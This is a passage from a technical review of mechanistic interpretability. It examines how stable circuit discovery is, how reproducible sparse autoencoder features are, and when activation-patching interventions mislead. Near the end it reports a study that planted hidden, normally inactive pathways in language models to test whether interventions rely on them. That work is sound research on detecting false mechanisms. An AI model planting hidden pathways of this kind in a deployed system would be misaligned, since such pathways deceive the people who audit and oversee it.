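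The kappa result holds up better, since it stays between 0.016 and 0.047 at every size. The study uses it to argue against the view that structurally different circuits can implement the same computation, which appears, for example, in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026). But a low kappa is expected for the least accurate circuits. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on size, and 51% is about what guessing between the two names would give. Two circuits whose accuracy is near chance will not agree on which sentences they get right, and neither is a serious account of the mechanism. The low kappa of the accurate circuits is more interesting, although it depends on the few sentences they get wrong.

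This check weakened another preregistered finding. Over all sizes, claims disagreed 33 percentage points more than the circuits' answers did. At six of the ten sizes, the gap was below the study's threshold of 10 points, and at five of those it was negative.

The sample also has problems. The study discarded 52.3% of its specifications because they yielded no claim under a rule fixed in advance. It discarded more for some metrics than for others, so the remaining specifications are not a balanced selection. One of the software's seven documented discovery objectives did not run at all on the software's own standard task. But the study covered only options that this software offers, and others used in the field might have added to the disagreement. All the results come from one model and one task. The study had preregistered a smaller replication on the model Pythia-160m but had not run it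 at the time of publication.

The study also proposes a test for whether a claim is "filable". The analyst lists every defensible option with a citation, publishes the program that turns circuits into claims, and reports the flip rate and the modal share. A claim is filable at tolerance α if the modal share is at least 1 − α, so a tolerance of 5% requires 95% of specifications to agree. The leading claim in this study has a modal share of 41.1% and would need a tolerance of about 59%.

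This test is attractive because a regulator does not have to decide which analytic choice is right, but the result depends heavily on which options the analyst lists. An analyst who considered only circuits of 5,000 edges or more would get a modal share of 100% for a claim that random circuits support equally well.

### Noise, choices and real differences

Even with identical settings, two analysts would get different circuits from different samples of sentences, so some of this variation doesn't come from judgement. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) breaks the process into stages. A researcher can measure exactly how swapping the activation on one edge changes the output for a single sentence. But a circuit for a whole task requires the average effect over all such sentences, which the researcher has to estimate from a sample. The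 researcher then uses a cut-off to choose which edges to keep.

Each stage of the analysis adds variation. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across sentences was about half the mean. Exact effects take a lot of compute, so most studies use attribution patching, a fast approximation that estimates the effect of every swap from gradients. With this approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. The cut-off adds further variation, because an edge that scores just above it in one sample and just below it in the next is included in the first circuit but not the second.

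Méloux and colleagues measured the total effect with the bootstrap, drawing 100 new datasets at random from the original sentences, with repetition allowed, and searching for a circuit in each. Across three tasks and three models, the average overlap between circuits was 0.561. It ranged from 0.33 for an instruction-tuned Llama model completing spans of years to 1.00 for GPT-2 small matching verbs to subjects.

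Freshly generated datasets gave a higher average, 0.790, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.799. It is odd that rewording the prompts changes a circuit less than resampling the same sentences does. The averages do not cover the same tasks, because the team did not paraphrase the verb task, but the order is the same without it (0.43 for resampling, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases). Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is fairly robust while individual edges vary.

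Changes of method had larger effects. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two specifications for the task with years produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only three, an overlap of 0.086. Both had a circuit error of about 20%, so there is no reason to prefer either on that measure. The lowest overlap the team found was 0.071, on the indirect object task, where circuits of six and nine edges shared one edge. This result is less informative because both circuits failed as explanations, since each disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs.

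Circuits with low overlap can also share a common core. Méloux and colleagues varied several choices at once for the years task in GPT-2 small and collected 330 circuits. Only 464 of the 32,491 possible edges appeared in any circuit, and seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. The analyst's choices mostly changed which of the other 457 edges were included, but an overlap index that counts every edge equally does not show this.

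Better estimation can remove some of the noise. The standard version of attribution patching moves the input in small steps from the corrupted sentence to the clean one and gives the gradient at every step the same weight. But an activation may change a lot in one step and hardly at all in the next. Wu, Tonin and Cevher weight each gradient by how far the activation moved in that step. They drew four samples of 1,000 sentences per task and compared the resulting circuits. In four models, the new method's circuits overlapped across samples about as much as the standard method's, and often more.

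It did not remove the dependence on wording. For the verb task in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Wu, Tonin and Cevher conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates. Since nobody can list every possible template, they doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task as people define it.

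This may not contradict the overlap of 0.799 under paraphrasing, because the two teams measured different things. Méloux and colleagues compared circuits that were each averaged over many prompts, while the later team compared circuits for single prompts. Méloux and colleagues also did not paraphrase the verb task. Averaging over several templates can produce a stable circuit that describes none of them well. If the later team is right, some disagreement between analysts who chose different prompts reflects a real difference inside the network. Larger samples would not remove that disagreement, and the analysts would have to make narrower claims.

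### What a stability guarantee covers

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) prove a form of stability rather than only measuring it. Their procedure works with any discovery method. It deletes each example from the dataset with a fixed probability *p*, runs the method on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. The procedure includes a component in the certified circuit if it appears in more than a share *τ* of the runs, and rules it out if it is absent from more than that share. Otherwise the procedure abstains and leaves the component out.

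The guarantee covers up to *r* changes to the dataset, where a change adds, removes or replaces one example:

*r* = log(1.5 − *τ*) / log *p*, rounded down

For the indirect object task, the team used 100 prompts, with *p* = 0.95 and *τ* = 0.90, which gives *r* = 9. Replacing nine prompts can change a run only if at least one of the nine survives deletion, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. A component that appeared in more than 90% of runs must therefore still appear in more than 53%, a majority. With ten replacements, this lower bound falls just below half.

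This argument proves slightly less than the theorem, which is that a certified component stays certified after the changes. The argument shows only that the component keeps its majority. That majority could still fall below the 90% threshold, in which case the procedure would abstain.

Certification also improved the circuits. On the indirect object task, the certified circuit reached perfect accuracy with 12.9% of the edges, while the ordinary circuit needed 30%. For an image classifier, certified circuits classified 95% of images correctly, compared with 83% for ordinary ones. The components whose inclusion depended on the exact choice of examples seem to have been largely unnecessary, and some of those in the image model reduced accuracy.

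Because *r* depends only on *p* and *τ*, an analyst can raise it by deleting more, so a large *r* is less impressive than it may look. For the task with years, the team deleted each of 100 prompts with probability 0.99, which gives *r* = 50 but leaves an average of one prompt per run. For images, with 50 examples per category, the main results guarantee stability against one change.

The guarantee also covers only changes in the examples, not changes in the ablation, metric or corrupted input. The procedure can be used with any discovery method, but the proof does not ensure that circuits certified using different methods will agree. Most of the variation in the August 2026 study came from choices of this kind. Anani and colleagues warn against treating certified circuits as complete accounts of a model's behaviour.

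### Why a stable result can still be wrong

Resampling exposes errors that vary between samples, but an error that affects every sample the same way looks like a stable finding. If every crocodile photograph in a dataset also showed water, components that respond to water would win nearly every vote, and the procedure would certify them.

A high overlap between circuits shows that the search keeps returning similar edges, but not that those edges reproduce the model's behavior. In Méloux and colleagues' results for the verb task in Llama-3.2-1B, circuits from freshly generated datasets had an average overlap of 0.80, yet when run alone they gave a different answer from the full model on 77% of inputs. The team tentatively proposes a minimum overlap of 0.8 under the bootstrap for calling a circuit stable. The overlap for this task under the bootstrap was only 0.66, so the circuit would fail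 that test.

A circuit can also be stable because it contains parts that the model needs for every task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, examined six tasks in five models with two to four billion parameters. They built a circuit for each example, then a common circuit for each task from the components that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits. These common circuits were consistent and causally important by the usual standards. With a standard gradient method, the common circuit typically covered 88.6% of the components in an example's own circuit. Removing it usually did more damage than removing a random set of components of the same size.

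The circuits were not specific to their tasks, however. Removing a different task's circuit reduced accuracy almost as much as removing the task's own circuit, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. The circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP layers. Li and Subramani then repeated the search with a second method. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. An analyst who used only the first method would have seen stable results and missed this effect.

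More data would not necessarily help. Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability, which larger samples or better estimates may reduce, from non-identifiability, which no amount of data can remove. Even when an analyst tests the hand-built XOR network on every possible input, its smallest error-free circuit still misrepresents neuron R.

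## Do different circuits or features mean different mechanisms?

Two circuits for the same behaviour may share few edges because the network has one mechanism with many interchangeable connections, and each search keeps a different selection of them. In that case, much of the disagreement between analysts is superficial. The network may instead have several mechanisms, with each search finding a different one, so that each analyst has described only part of what the network does.

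Counting shared edges cannot distinguish these cases. Researchers have to test what the circuits do, for example by running each circuit on inputs that weren't used to find it.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on a simple copying task. The model reads five unrelated words, a sixth word, ten distractor words, and then the first five again, after which it should predict the sixth. The rule is the same for rare and common words, so the team could vary word frequency without changing the task. They drew the words from one of four frequency bands or from a control mixture. For each of these five conditions, they searched for a circuit three times in each of five Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

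The 75 circuits looked specialised. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 between circuits for the same band and 0.366 between circuits for different bands. The gap was small in every model, but its confidence interval always excluded zero. Circuits for rarer words were also slightly larger in the four bigger models. An analyst who compared only edges could conclude that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

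The circuits looked more alike in tests of function. In the largest model, circuits were 88% accurate on their own band and 86% accurate on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. When the search was run three times on the same band in the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges recurred in all three runs, yet the circuits generally did as well on each other's test data as on their own.

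One of the paper's headline figures, a ratio of 97%, adds less than it seems to. The team added "band-specific" edges to the common edges, which were found in all five conditions, and compared the gain in accuracy on other bands with the gain on the edges' own band. In the largest model these gains were 0.733 and 0.756, which gives the 97%. The paper defines band-specific edges as those found in only one condition, and reports elsewhere that such edges contribute almost nothing. But in every model, the gain on the edges' own band equals the whole gap in accuracy between the common edges and the full circuit. The test therefore seems to have added all the circuit's edges except the common ones, in which case the 97% mostly restates the comparison between 88% and 86%.

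The circuits are not fully interchangeable either. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, but circuits for common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. A replication on matching verbs to subjects supports this explanation, since rare-word circuits were not consistently larger there and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

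The team also swapped activations at the final position between sequences from different bands. The model followed the swapped-in sequence almost exactly as often as it did for swaps within a band. This shows that the model stores the answer in the same form for all bands. It is weaker evidence about how the model finds the answer, because the swap worked best in late layers, where the activations may already contain the answer.

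### Could the tests have detected two mechanisms?

To check this, the team trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A token at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a fixed table memorised during training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating the MLPs in those layers did the reverse.

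The same procedure found a clear difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules, which is not far above the 0.141 expected from their sizes alone. Adding the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

The procedure can therefore detect separate mechanisms, but this was an easy case because one rule relied on attention heads and the other on MLPs. Two ways of copying inside a pretrained model would probably have more in common, so the control does not show that the tests could separate them.

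### How much of a component belongs to the circuit?

The result also depends on what researchers leave intact when they run a circuit. Suppose an attention head has edges to 30 later components and the circuit includes only one of those edges. An edge-level evaluation preserves that edge and ablates the other 29. A source-level evaluation preserves all 30, because the head is the source of at least one edge in the circuit.

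According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies use source-level evaluation. In their largest model, the edges found in all five conditions reached about 12% accuracy under edge-level evaluation and about 97% under source-level evaluation, an inflation of 85 percentage points, compared with 22 in their smallest model. Source-level scores can therefore make an incomplete set of edges look like a working circuit and circuits with the same heads but different connections look equally good.

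The team recommends edge-level scores as the main measure. These scores are right for claims about connections, but an explanation that only names heads doesn't specify which of their connections matter, so a source-level test suits it better.

### One circuit can contain several mechanisms

Rai and colleagues studied the reverse problem, in which a single faithful circuit combines several mechanisms. They gave Llama 3.1 8B addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. The circuit for addition had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the boxes. The circuit for the boxes had 0.60 on the boxes and 0.12 on addition. They then searched for one circuit on an even mixture of the two tasks, which scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. About 98% of its edges came from one or both of the separate circuits. An analyst could not tell from its faithfulness scores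 that it combined two mechanisms.

They then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks, varying the wording, complexity or subject matter, and compared 136 pairs of versions across three models. In 43 pairs, each version's circuit also worked on the other version. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in seven pairs neither did.

The seven pairs are the best evidence of different mechanisms. A one-way result is ambiguous, because one circuit may contain the other. The copying circuits for rarer and more common words show a similar asymmetry in the largest Pythia model, where circuit size is a plausible explanation. Overlap was again a poor guide, with a median of 0.45 for the seven pairs, 0.55 for the one-way pairs and 0.54 for the pairs that worked both ways.

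The proposed remedy, data-driven circuit discovery, estimates how much each edge contributes to the answer on each example, clusters the examples with similar patterns, and finds a circuit for each cluster. When the dataset mixed different tasks, every cluster contained examples from only one task. For the seven pairs, the clusters mostly separated the two versions. The clusters' circuits clearly divided the versions between them in four of the pairs, compared with two when the examples were grouped randomly.

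For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than splitting the examples at random. Rai and colleagues also set the number of clusters in these tests to match the number of versions. The method can therefore suggest where a task divides, but it cannot yet show how many mechanisms the task has. The researchers treat the clusters as hypotheses.

### Searching for circuits that do not overlap

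In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for different circuits in GPT-2 small that perform the indirect object task. After finding one, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, yet each produced the right name every time. The researchers conclude that several mechanisms coexist in the model and are active in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which compensate only after damage.

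Several of the results fit a common core at least as well as they fit separate mechanisms. Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges, but these two shared twice as many despite the penalty. In 20 searches with the penalty, 11 edges appeared in every circuit, where random selection would leave almost none. Those 11 edges alone were over 90% accurate. A fully independent second mechanism should also have kept working when the first circuit was removed from the model, but accuracy fell to 46% even with more than 90% of the second circuit's edges still in place.

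Chen and colleagues reduced the core further, to three edges that alone were 86.7% accurate. These edges run from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to head 10.7, and from head 10.7 to the output. Removing any one of them from the full model barely changed its accuracy, which the researchers take as evidence that the model has no indispensable components. But removing any two cut accuracy to about 31%.

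Head 10.7 is the copy suppression head that McDougall and colleagues studied, and in the intact model it lowers the score of the right answer. The three-edge circuit sets the inputs that control the head's attention to zero, so the head attends equally to every word. The circuit probably succeeds because the head then lowers the score of "John", which occurs twice, more than that of "Mary". If so, the circuit solves the task in a way the intact model does not, much like the smallest circuit in the hand-built XOR network. Finding an accurate new circuit would then be weak evidence that the model contains a new mechanism.

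### Separate groups of neurons that change the same answer

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested small groups of neurons on two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. In 28 of 32 cases across three models with one to two billion parameters, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, which never happened with random neurons.

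Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested all of them. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This was more common when the model was unsure, happening in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer led the intermediate one by less than 4 logits and in four of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz calls this result exploratory, partly because he chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data.

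The neurons' effects roughly add up, which suggests a simple explanation for why separate subsets can each change the answer. Suppose each of the 12 neurons reduces the lead by 0.5. If the lead is 2, any five neurons change the answer, and the 12 contain two separate groups of five. If the lead is 4, it takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine overlap. The neurons do the same thing in both cases, so separate subsets need not be separate mechanisms.

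The groups had similar effects when Yavuz reworded a question, but much weaker effects on other questions. In another experiment, on capital cities, setting a group of 12 neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by about a quarter, even on questions that Yavuz had not used to choose the neurons. But replacing their activations with those from other questions changed almost nothing, because the activations hardly varied between questions. The answers depended on a nearly constant signal from these neurons, not on information about a particular city. So an effect that carries over to new questions doesn't show that a group does anything specific to the question.

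### Why does agreement on single examples look so low?

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, the preregistered study of analytic choices, Mahale (2026) took the near-zero kappa (agreement beyond chance) as evidence that circuits are not functionally interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded the opposite. In their four larger models, pairs of circuits were either both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of examples.

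Most of this contrast comes from the scoring. The 78% to 93% range is raw agreement, not corrected for chance. Circuits in these four models were on average 88% to 96% accurate, and at that accuracy even circuits with unrelated errors would agree on 79% to 92% of examples. The observed range is therefore compatible with a kappa near zero, though it does not determine kappa for any one model. Mahale's most accurate circuits also had a raw agreement of 92%, but their kappa was below 0.05.

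A low kappa does not establish different mechanisms either. Ablation disturbs the activations a circuit receives, which can change its answer when the decision is close. Two circuits that omit different edges are disturbed differently, so they could make different mistakes even if they contain the same mechanism. Zhang and colleagues found that the mistakes of the 2022 indirect object circuit were largely specific to it.

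Circuit size explains part of the difference in raw agreement. Mahale's smallest circuits did little better than guessing, while nearly all the copying circuits kept at least 80% of their model's accuracy. But size cannot explain why kappa was also low for the accurate circuits.

The range of settings may matter more. Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly kept the method fixed and changed only the words, whereas Mahale varied seven analytic choices. The copying study did repeat its comparison with a second discovery method. That method chose substantially different edges, and a circuit's own band again had no consistent advantage. But the study compared bands only within each method, so it did not test whether the two methods' circuits compute the same thing.

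The tasks also differ, and Rai and colleagues tested both kinds. On a copying task similar to Bayat Makou's, circuits worked in both directions in all nine pairs of versions. On the indirect object task, they did so in only three of 21 pairs, and four pairs failed in both directions. Copying may have one mechanism in these models, and the indirect object task may have more than one. If so, each conclusion could be right for its own task.

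An experiment could separate these explanations by studying both tasks in one model. Pythia-160m is a natural choice because it performs both, and Mahale has planned a replication on it. Researchers would compare circuits of similar size and accuracy, found with different methods and settings. They would score each example by its logit difference, which contains more information than whether the answer was right. They would also run each circuit several times with different corrupted inputs. If the scores differ no more between two circuits than between runs of the same circuit, the differences are probably noise from the ablation.

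Two interventions would then test the mechanisms directly. The researchers could remove the edges found only in circuit A from the full model, then those found only in circuit B, then both sets together. If the behaviour survives each separate removal but not the joint one, the model has two working routes for at least part of the task. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence cannot establish this without such removals. Two routes could still run the same algorithm, so the researchers would also copy an intermediate value, such as which name occurs twice, from one circuit into the other. This should have the predicted effect if both circuits compute and use the value in the same form.

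### Do the same features appear twice?

Some researchers build circuits from features instead of heads and MLPs. They usually find the features with sparse autoencoders, which approximate each activation as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. Each feature has its own direction, and training adjusts the directions so that the sum closely matches the activation. Training starts from random values set by a number called the seed, so two runs with different seeds can learn different features from the same data.

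Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much features differ between training runs. They paired the features from two runs and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. In Pythia-160M, 42% of the roughly 33,000 features per run were shared, compared with 30% of the 131,000 in Llama 3 8B. Across nine Pythia runs, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in no other run.

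Some of these unmatched features still had a clear meaning. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest counterpart in another run was active on fragments of longer words. A single run therefore misses features that another would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but not a complete list of what the model uses.

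In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2 to estimate how often each feature recurs. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs, but about 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of runs and about 10% in at most 5%. The higher average is probably partly due to the shorter lists, since Paulo and Belrose found that longer lists overlap less.

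The stable features were also more important. Removing them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to surface details, such as fragments of words. Longer training reduced their number only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. In an older type of autoencoder, fewer than 1% of features were unstable, but the reconstructions were less accurate.

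In a control experiment with a randomly initialised GPT-2, few features were stable, but automatically generated explanations of the features could still score well. A plausible label is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects anything the model learned, so it is worth also measuring whether features recur.

### Are the subspaces more stable than the features?

An unstable feature may still describe something real. Suppose one run yields directions at 0° and 90° in a plane, and another yields directions at 60° and 150°. Both pairs span the same plane, but the direction at 0° has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with its closest counterpart, so it counts as missing from the other run.

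Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data made from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and 20 lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run. The features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, although the runs agreed much better on the space these features spanned.

They found a similar pattern in GPT-2, where the space spanned by one run's unstable features closely approximated the space spanned by another's. But this space is much larger than a plane. By their measure, it has about 60% as many dimensions as the full activation space (roughly 450 to 500 out of 768), and any two spaces that large must overlap considerably. The artificial data show that a choice of axes can cause instability, but the researchers accept that it may not explain every unstable feature.

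*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a narrower case, in which a few extremely large activations in a language model give the data one dominant direction. It reports that separately trained autoencoders reconstruct this direction from different features, which can then top a ranking of features by importance. Two analysts who compared such rankings would see a disagreement about which features matter most, even though their autoencoders had reconstructed the same direction.

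These results make it unlikely that current autoencoders find a canonical set of features, meaning the one set of basic units that any good method should recover. Besides varying with the seed, features can change with the length of the list, as Leask and colleagues (2025) found in work cited by Gerasimov and colleagues. A single feature in a short list can become several more specific ones in a longer list, and neither version is obviously right. Some properties may have no natural axes. The position of a number on a circle, as in the trigonometric account of addition, needs two dimensions, and many pairs of directions describe it equally well.

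*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends looking for the level of description at which a finding stays the same. Different attention heads can run the same algorithm, and a subspace can persist while its features change. But stability alone isn't enough to choose the level, because very coarse descriptions are trivially stable. For example, GPT-2's full activation space is the same for every seed, but naming it explains nothing about the model.

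## When does a successful intervention show how a network works?

Much of the evidence in these disputes comes from experiments in which researchers change an activation and count it as support for their explanation when the network's answer changes as predicted. But an intervention can produce the predicted answer through a mechanism that the network never uses on ordinary inputs. In that case, the explanation is false even though the researchers can control the behaviour.

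### A patch that works through an idle neuron

An interchange intervention can replace a whole activation or only its position along one direction, which researchers call subspace patching. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warned that subspace patching can succeed by activating a normally inactive pathway. They illustrated this with a toy network that takes a number *x* and outputs the same number. It has three hidden neurons:

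- Neuron 1 copies *x*, but nothing later in the network reads it.
- Neuron 2 is always 0, but the output would rise by twice any other value it took.
- Neuron 3 copies *x* and passes it to the output.

If *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₃ are the neurons' activations, the output is 2*h*₂ + *h*₃.

Suppose the network runs on −1, and a researcher patches in activations from a run on 1. Neuron 3 stays at −1 throughout, so we only need to track neurons 1 and 2. To patch along the sum of their directions, the researcher replaces *h*₁ + *h*₂ with its value from the other run, which is 1, and leaves *h*₁ − *h*₂ at −1. This makes *h*₁ = 0 and *h*₂ = 1.

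| What the researcher replaces | (*h*₁, *h*₂) afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| Neuron 1 | (1, 0) | −1 |
| Neuron 2 | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| Both neurons | (1, 0) | −1 |
| Only their sum | (0, 1) | 1 |

Only the last patch changes the answer. It combines neuron 1, which varies with *x*, and neuron 2, which affects the output, although the network never connects the two. The parasite features described earlier combine two directions in the same way. A researcher who tried only this patch would conclude that neurons 1 and 2 carry *x* to the output, when only neuron 3 does.

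Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They searched an MLP between the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Movers for a direction that encodes name position in the indirect object task. Earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little. Patching the direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, measured by the logit difference. When they dropped the part of the direction that has no effect on the MLP's output, the patch removed only 13.5%. Patching all the MLP's hidden activations slightly strengthened the preference.

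A direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. Patching it made the model favour the wrong name on average, though less strongly than the model had favoured the right one. This held even after removing the part of the direction that the Name Movers ignore. For the MLP, by contrast, the team found an even more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so a successful patch there is poor evidence about what the MLP learned.

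### Where the two sides disagreed

Wu, Geiger and colleagues had helped develop distributed alignment search, the method that found the MLP direction. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), they rejected the word "illusion". (They are a different team from the Wu and colleagues who studied group multiplication.)

Some of the disagreement is factual. The MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of trials. Wu and colleagues got about the same figure and interpreted it as a failure to find anything, since patching the residual stream changed the answer in 70% of trials. They also pointed out that a patch can halve a logit difference without mattering much. For example, it could shift the probabilities of the two names from 50.5% and 49.5% to 50.25% and 49.75%, which leaves the answer the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that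 several components often share one function, so a component can be important even if it can't change the answer alone. Patching several such components together would test this.

In a second experiment, on facts such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. Wu and colleagues objected that such a direction only has to reproduce the other fact's answer, and probably works for no other pair. This is a good objection to the second experiment but not to the first, in which Makelov's team tested its directions on new names and sentence templates.

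The reply also challenged the test for illusions. Neuron 3 is the real mechanism in the toy network, yet dropping the part of its direction that the output ignores leaves only 20% of the patch's effect, so the test would reject the right answer. However, this calculation leaves the remaining part of the direction at its shortened length, whereas Makelov and colleagues patch along the whole line it spans. With their method, the patch keeps its full effect. The patch along the sum of neurons 1 and 2 also keeps its full effect, because the toy output depends on only one direction and dropping everything else always leaves the same line. The test therefore cannot distinguish the two cases in the toy network, although replacing both neurons 1 and 2 can. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output depends on hundreds of directions.

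The rest of the dispute is about what an explanation should achieve. Wu and colleagues consider an explanation faithful to the extent that interventions on the network have the effects the proposed algorithm predicts. Makelov and colleagues also require the patched direction to be one that the network itself uses for the task, though they admit that a true mechanistic explanation is hard to define.

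The toy network shows why these standards can lead to different conclusions. Let *s* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ and *d* = *h*₁ − *h*₂. Both equal *x* on every input, and the output is *s* − *d* + *h*₃, or *x* − *x* + *x*. In this description, *s* carries *x* to the output and *d* cancels it. Wu and colleagues accept this as one of several valid abstractions. Makelov and colleagues accept it for the toy network but find it implausible in GPT-2. They argue that almost any MLP between two communicating components contains such a direction, and they doubt that all these MLPs make contributions to the task that cancel out.

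The full description with *s* and *d* makes no false predictions, but reporting *s* alone wrongly implies that replacing both neurons would change the output. An analyst who has found a direction that works should therefore also patch the whole component that contains it.

### From information to organisation

Hu and colleagues draw on the history of neuroscience to separate questions that a single experiment can seem to answer at once: whether the information is present in the network, whether the network uses it, whether a given component affects the behaviour, what that component does, and how the components depend on one another. Evidence for one answer is often mistaken for evidence about the next question.

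Researchers can easily misjudge even whether a network contains a piece of information. The Othello network represented each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent, so linear probes for disc colour did badly. That result could have been mistaken for evidence that the network barely tracked the discs.

A successful probe does not show that a network uses the information the probe finds. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner compare probing to working out a word from the ripples made by block letters thrown into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might manage it, but the pond does not represent the word. Language models likewise encode some linguistic properties that their task does not require. A probe tests only whether an activation pattern carries information about a feature. On the philosophical account they adopt,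 the pattern represents the feature only if it also affects behaviour in a way relevant to the task and can misrepresent the feature.

Ablation tests whether a component matters, but self-repair can hide a component's importance, as it did for the three Name Movers in GPT-2 small. When later components partly compensate for the loss of a head, the measured drop is the head's contribution minus the compensation, which varies between inputs. If a head adds 2 to the logit difference and later heads restore 1.9, the drop is only 0.1 and the head looks irrelevant. Researchers can catch this error by also measuring what the head adds to the output in the intact model. The opposite error occurs in subspace patching when an unimportant direction has a large effect because the patch triggers a response that the network does not normally make.

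Ablation can also exaggerate a component's importance. Suddenly silencing one song region in a zebra finch's brain immediately disrupts the bird's singing, yet birds with permanent damage to that region recover. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disturbs downstream circuits, so the immediate effect does not measure what the region contributes.

An intervention can show that a component matters without showing what it does. The interventions that seemed to support coset detection in group multiplication had similar effects in networks with no exact cosets to detect. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation a component is thought to perform, then predicting which later quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave unchanged.

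Knowing what the parts of a network do does not establish how they are organised, as an experiment on mice shows. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in a motor area on both sides of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. The two sides might maintain this activity independently, hold redundant copies of it, or depend on each other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but soon recovered. This result alone did not show whether the silenced side had restored itself or had help from the other. When the researchers silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. Together, the results suggest that either side can maintain the activity and help restore it in the other.

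### Activations the network never produces

The toy patch put neurons 1 and 2 in the state (0, 1), which no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) that common interventions often produce such states. Suppose a network's normal activations for one class fill a disc of radius 1. If a researcher takes the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. They proved that combining coordinates in this way can produce a point outside any shape except a box aligned with the axes. In trained models, they found that three popular methods, including distributed alignment search, produced unusual activations.

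Such activations are harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but they are a problem if they trigger a hidden pathway, one that is inactive on natural inputs. In one small example, Grant and colleagues take two inputs from class B and add the average difference between classes A and B. The network then assigns both to A. The deciding neuron for one input is also active for real members of A, while the deciding neuron for the other is inactive on every natural input in the example. The intervention has a success rate of 100%, but only one success reflects the normal mechanism.

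Both successes show that the intervention can control the answer, but the second is no evidence about how the network normally recognises A. Grant and colleagues reduced this problem by training interventions to stay closer to natural activations, without losing accuracy in a seven-billion-parameter language model. They caution that a hidden pathway may still be active even when the distance is smaller.

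Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance is a useful warning sign. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to seven billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every prompt in the study, so the models behaved as before. They switched the pathways off to see which successful interventions had relied on them.

When the task was to choose between "he" and "she", two standard measures of distance from natural activations did worse than chance at identifying the false successes in every model, because the false successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the activations can trigger a planted pathway, whereas the real mechanism often needs a larger one.

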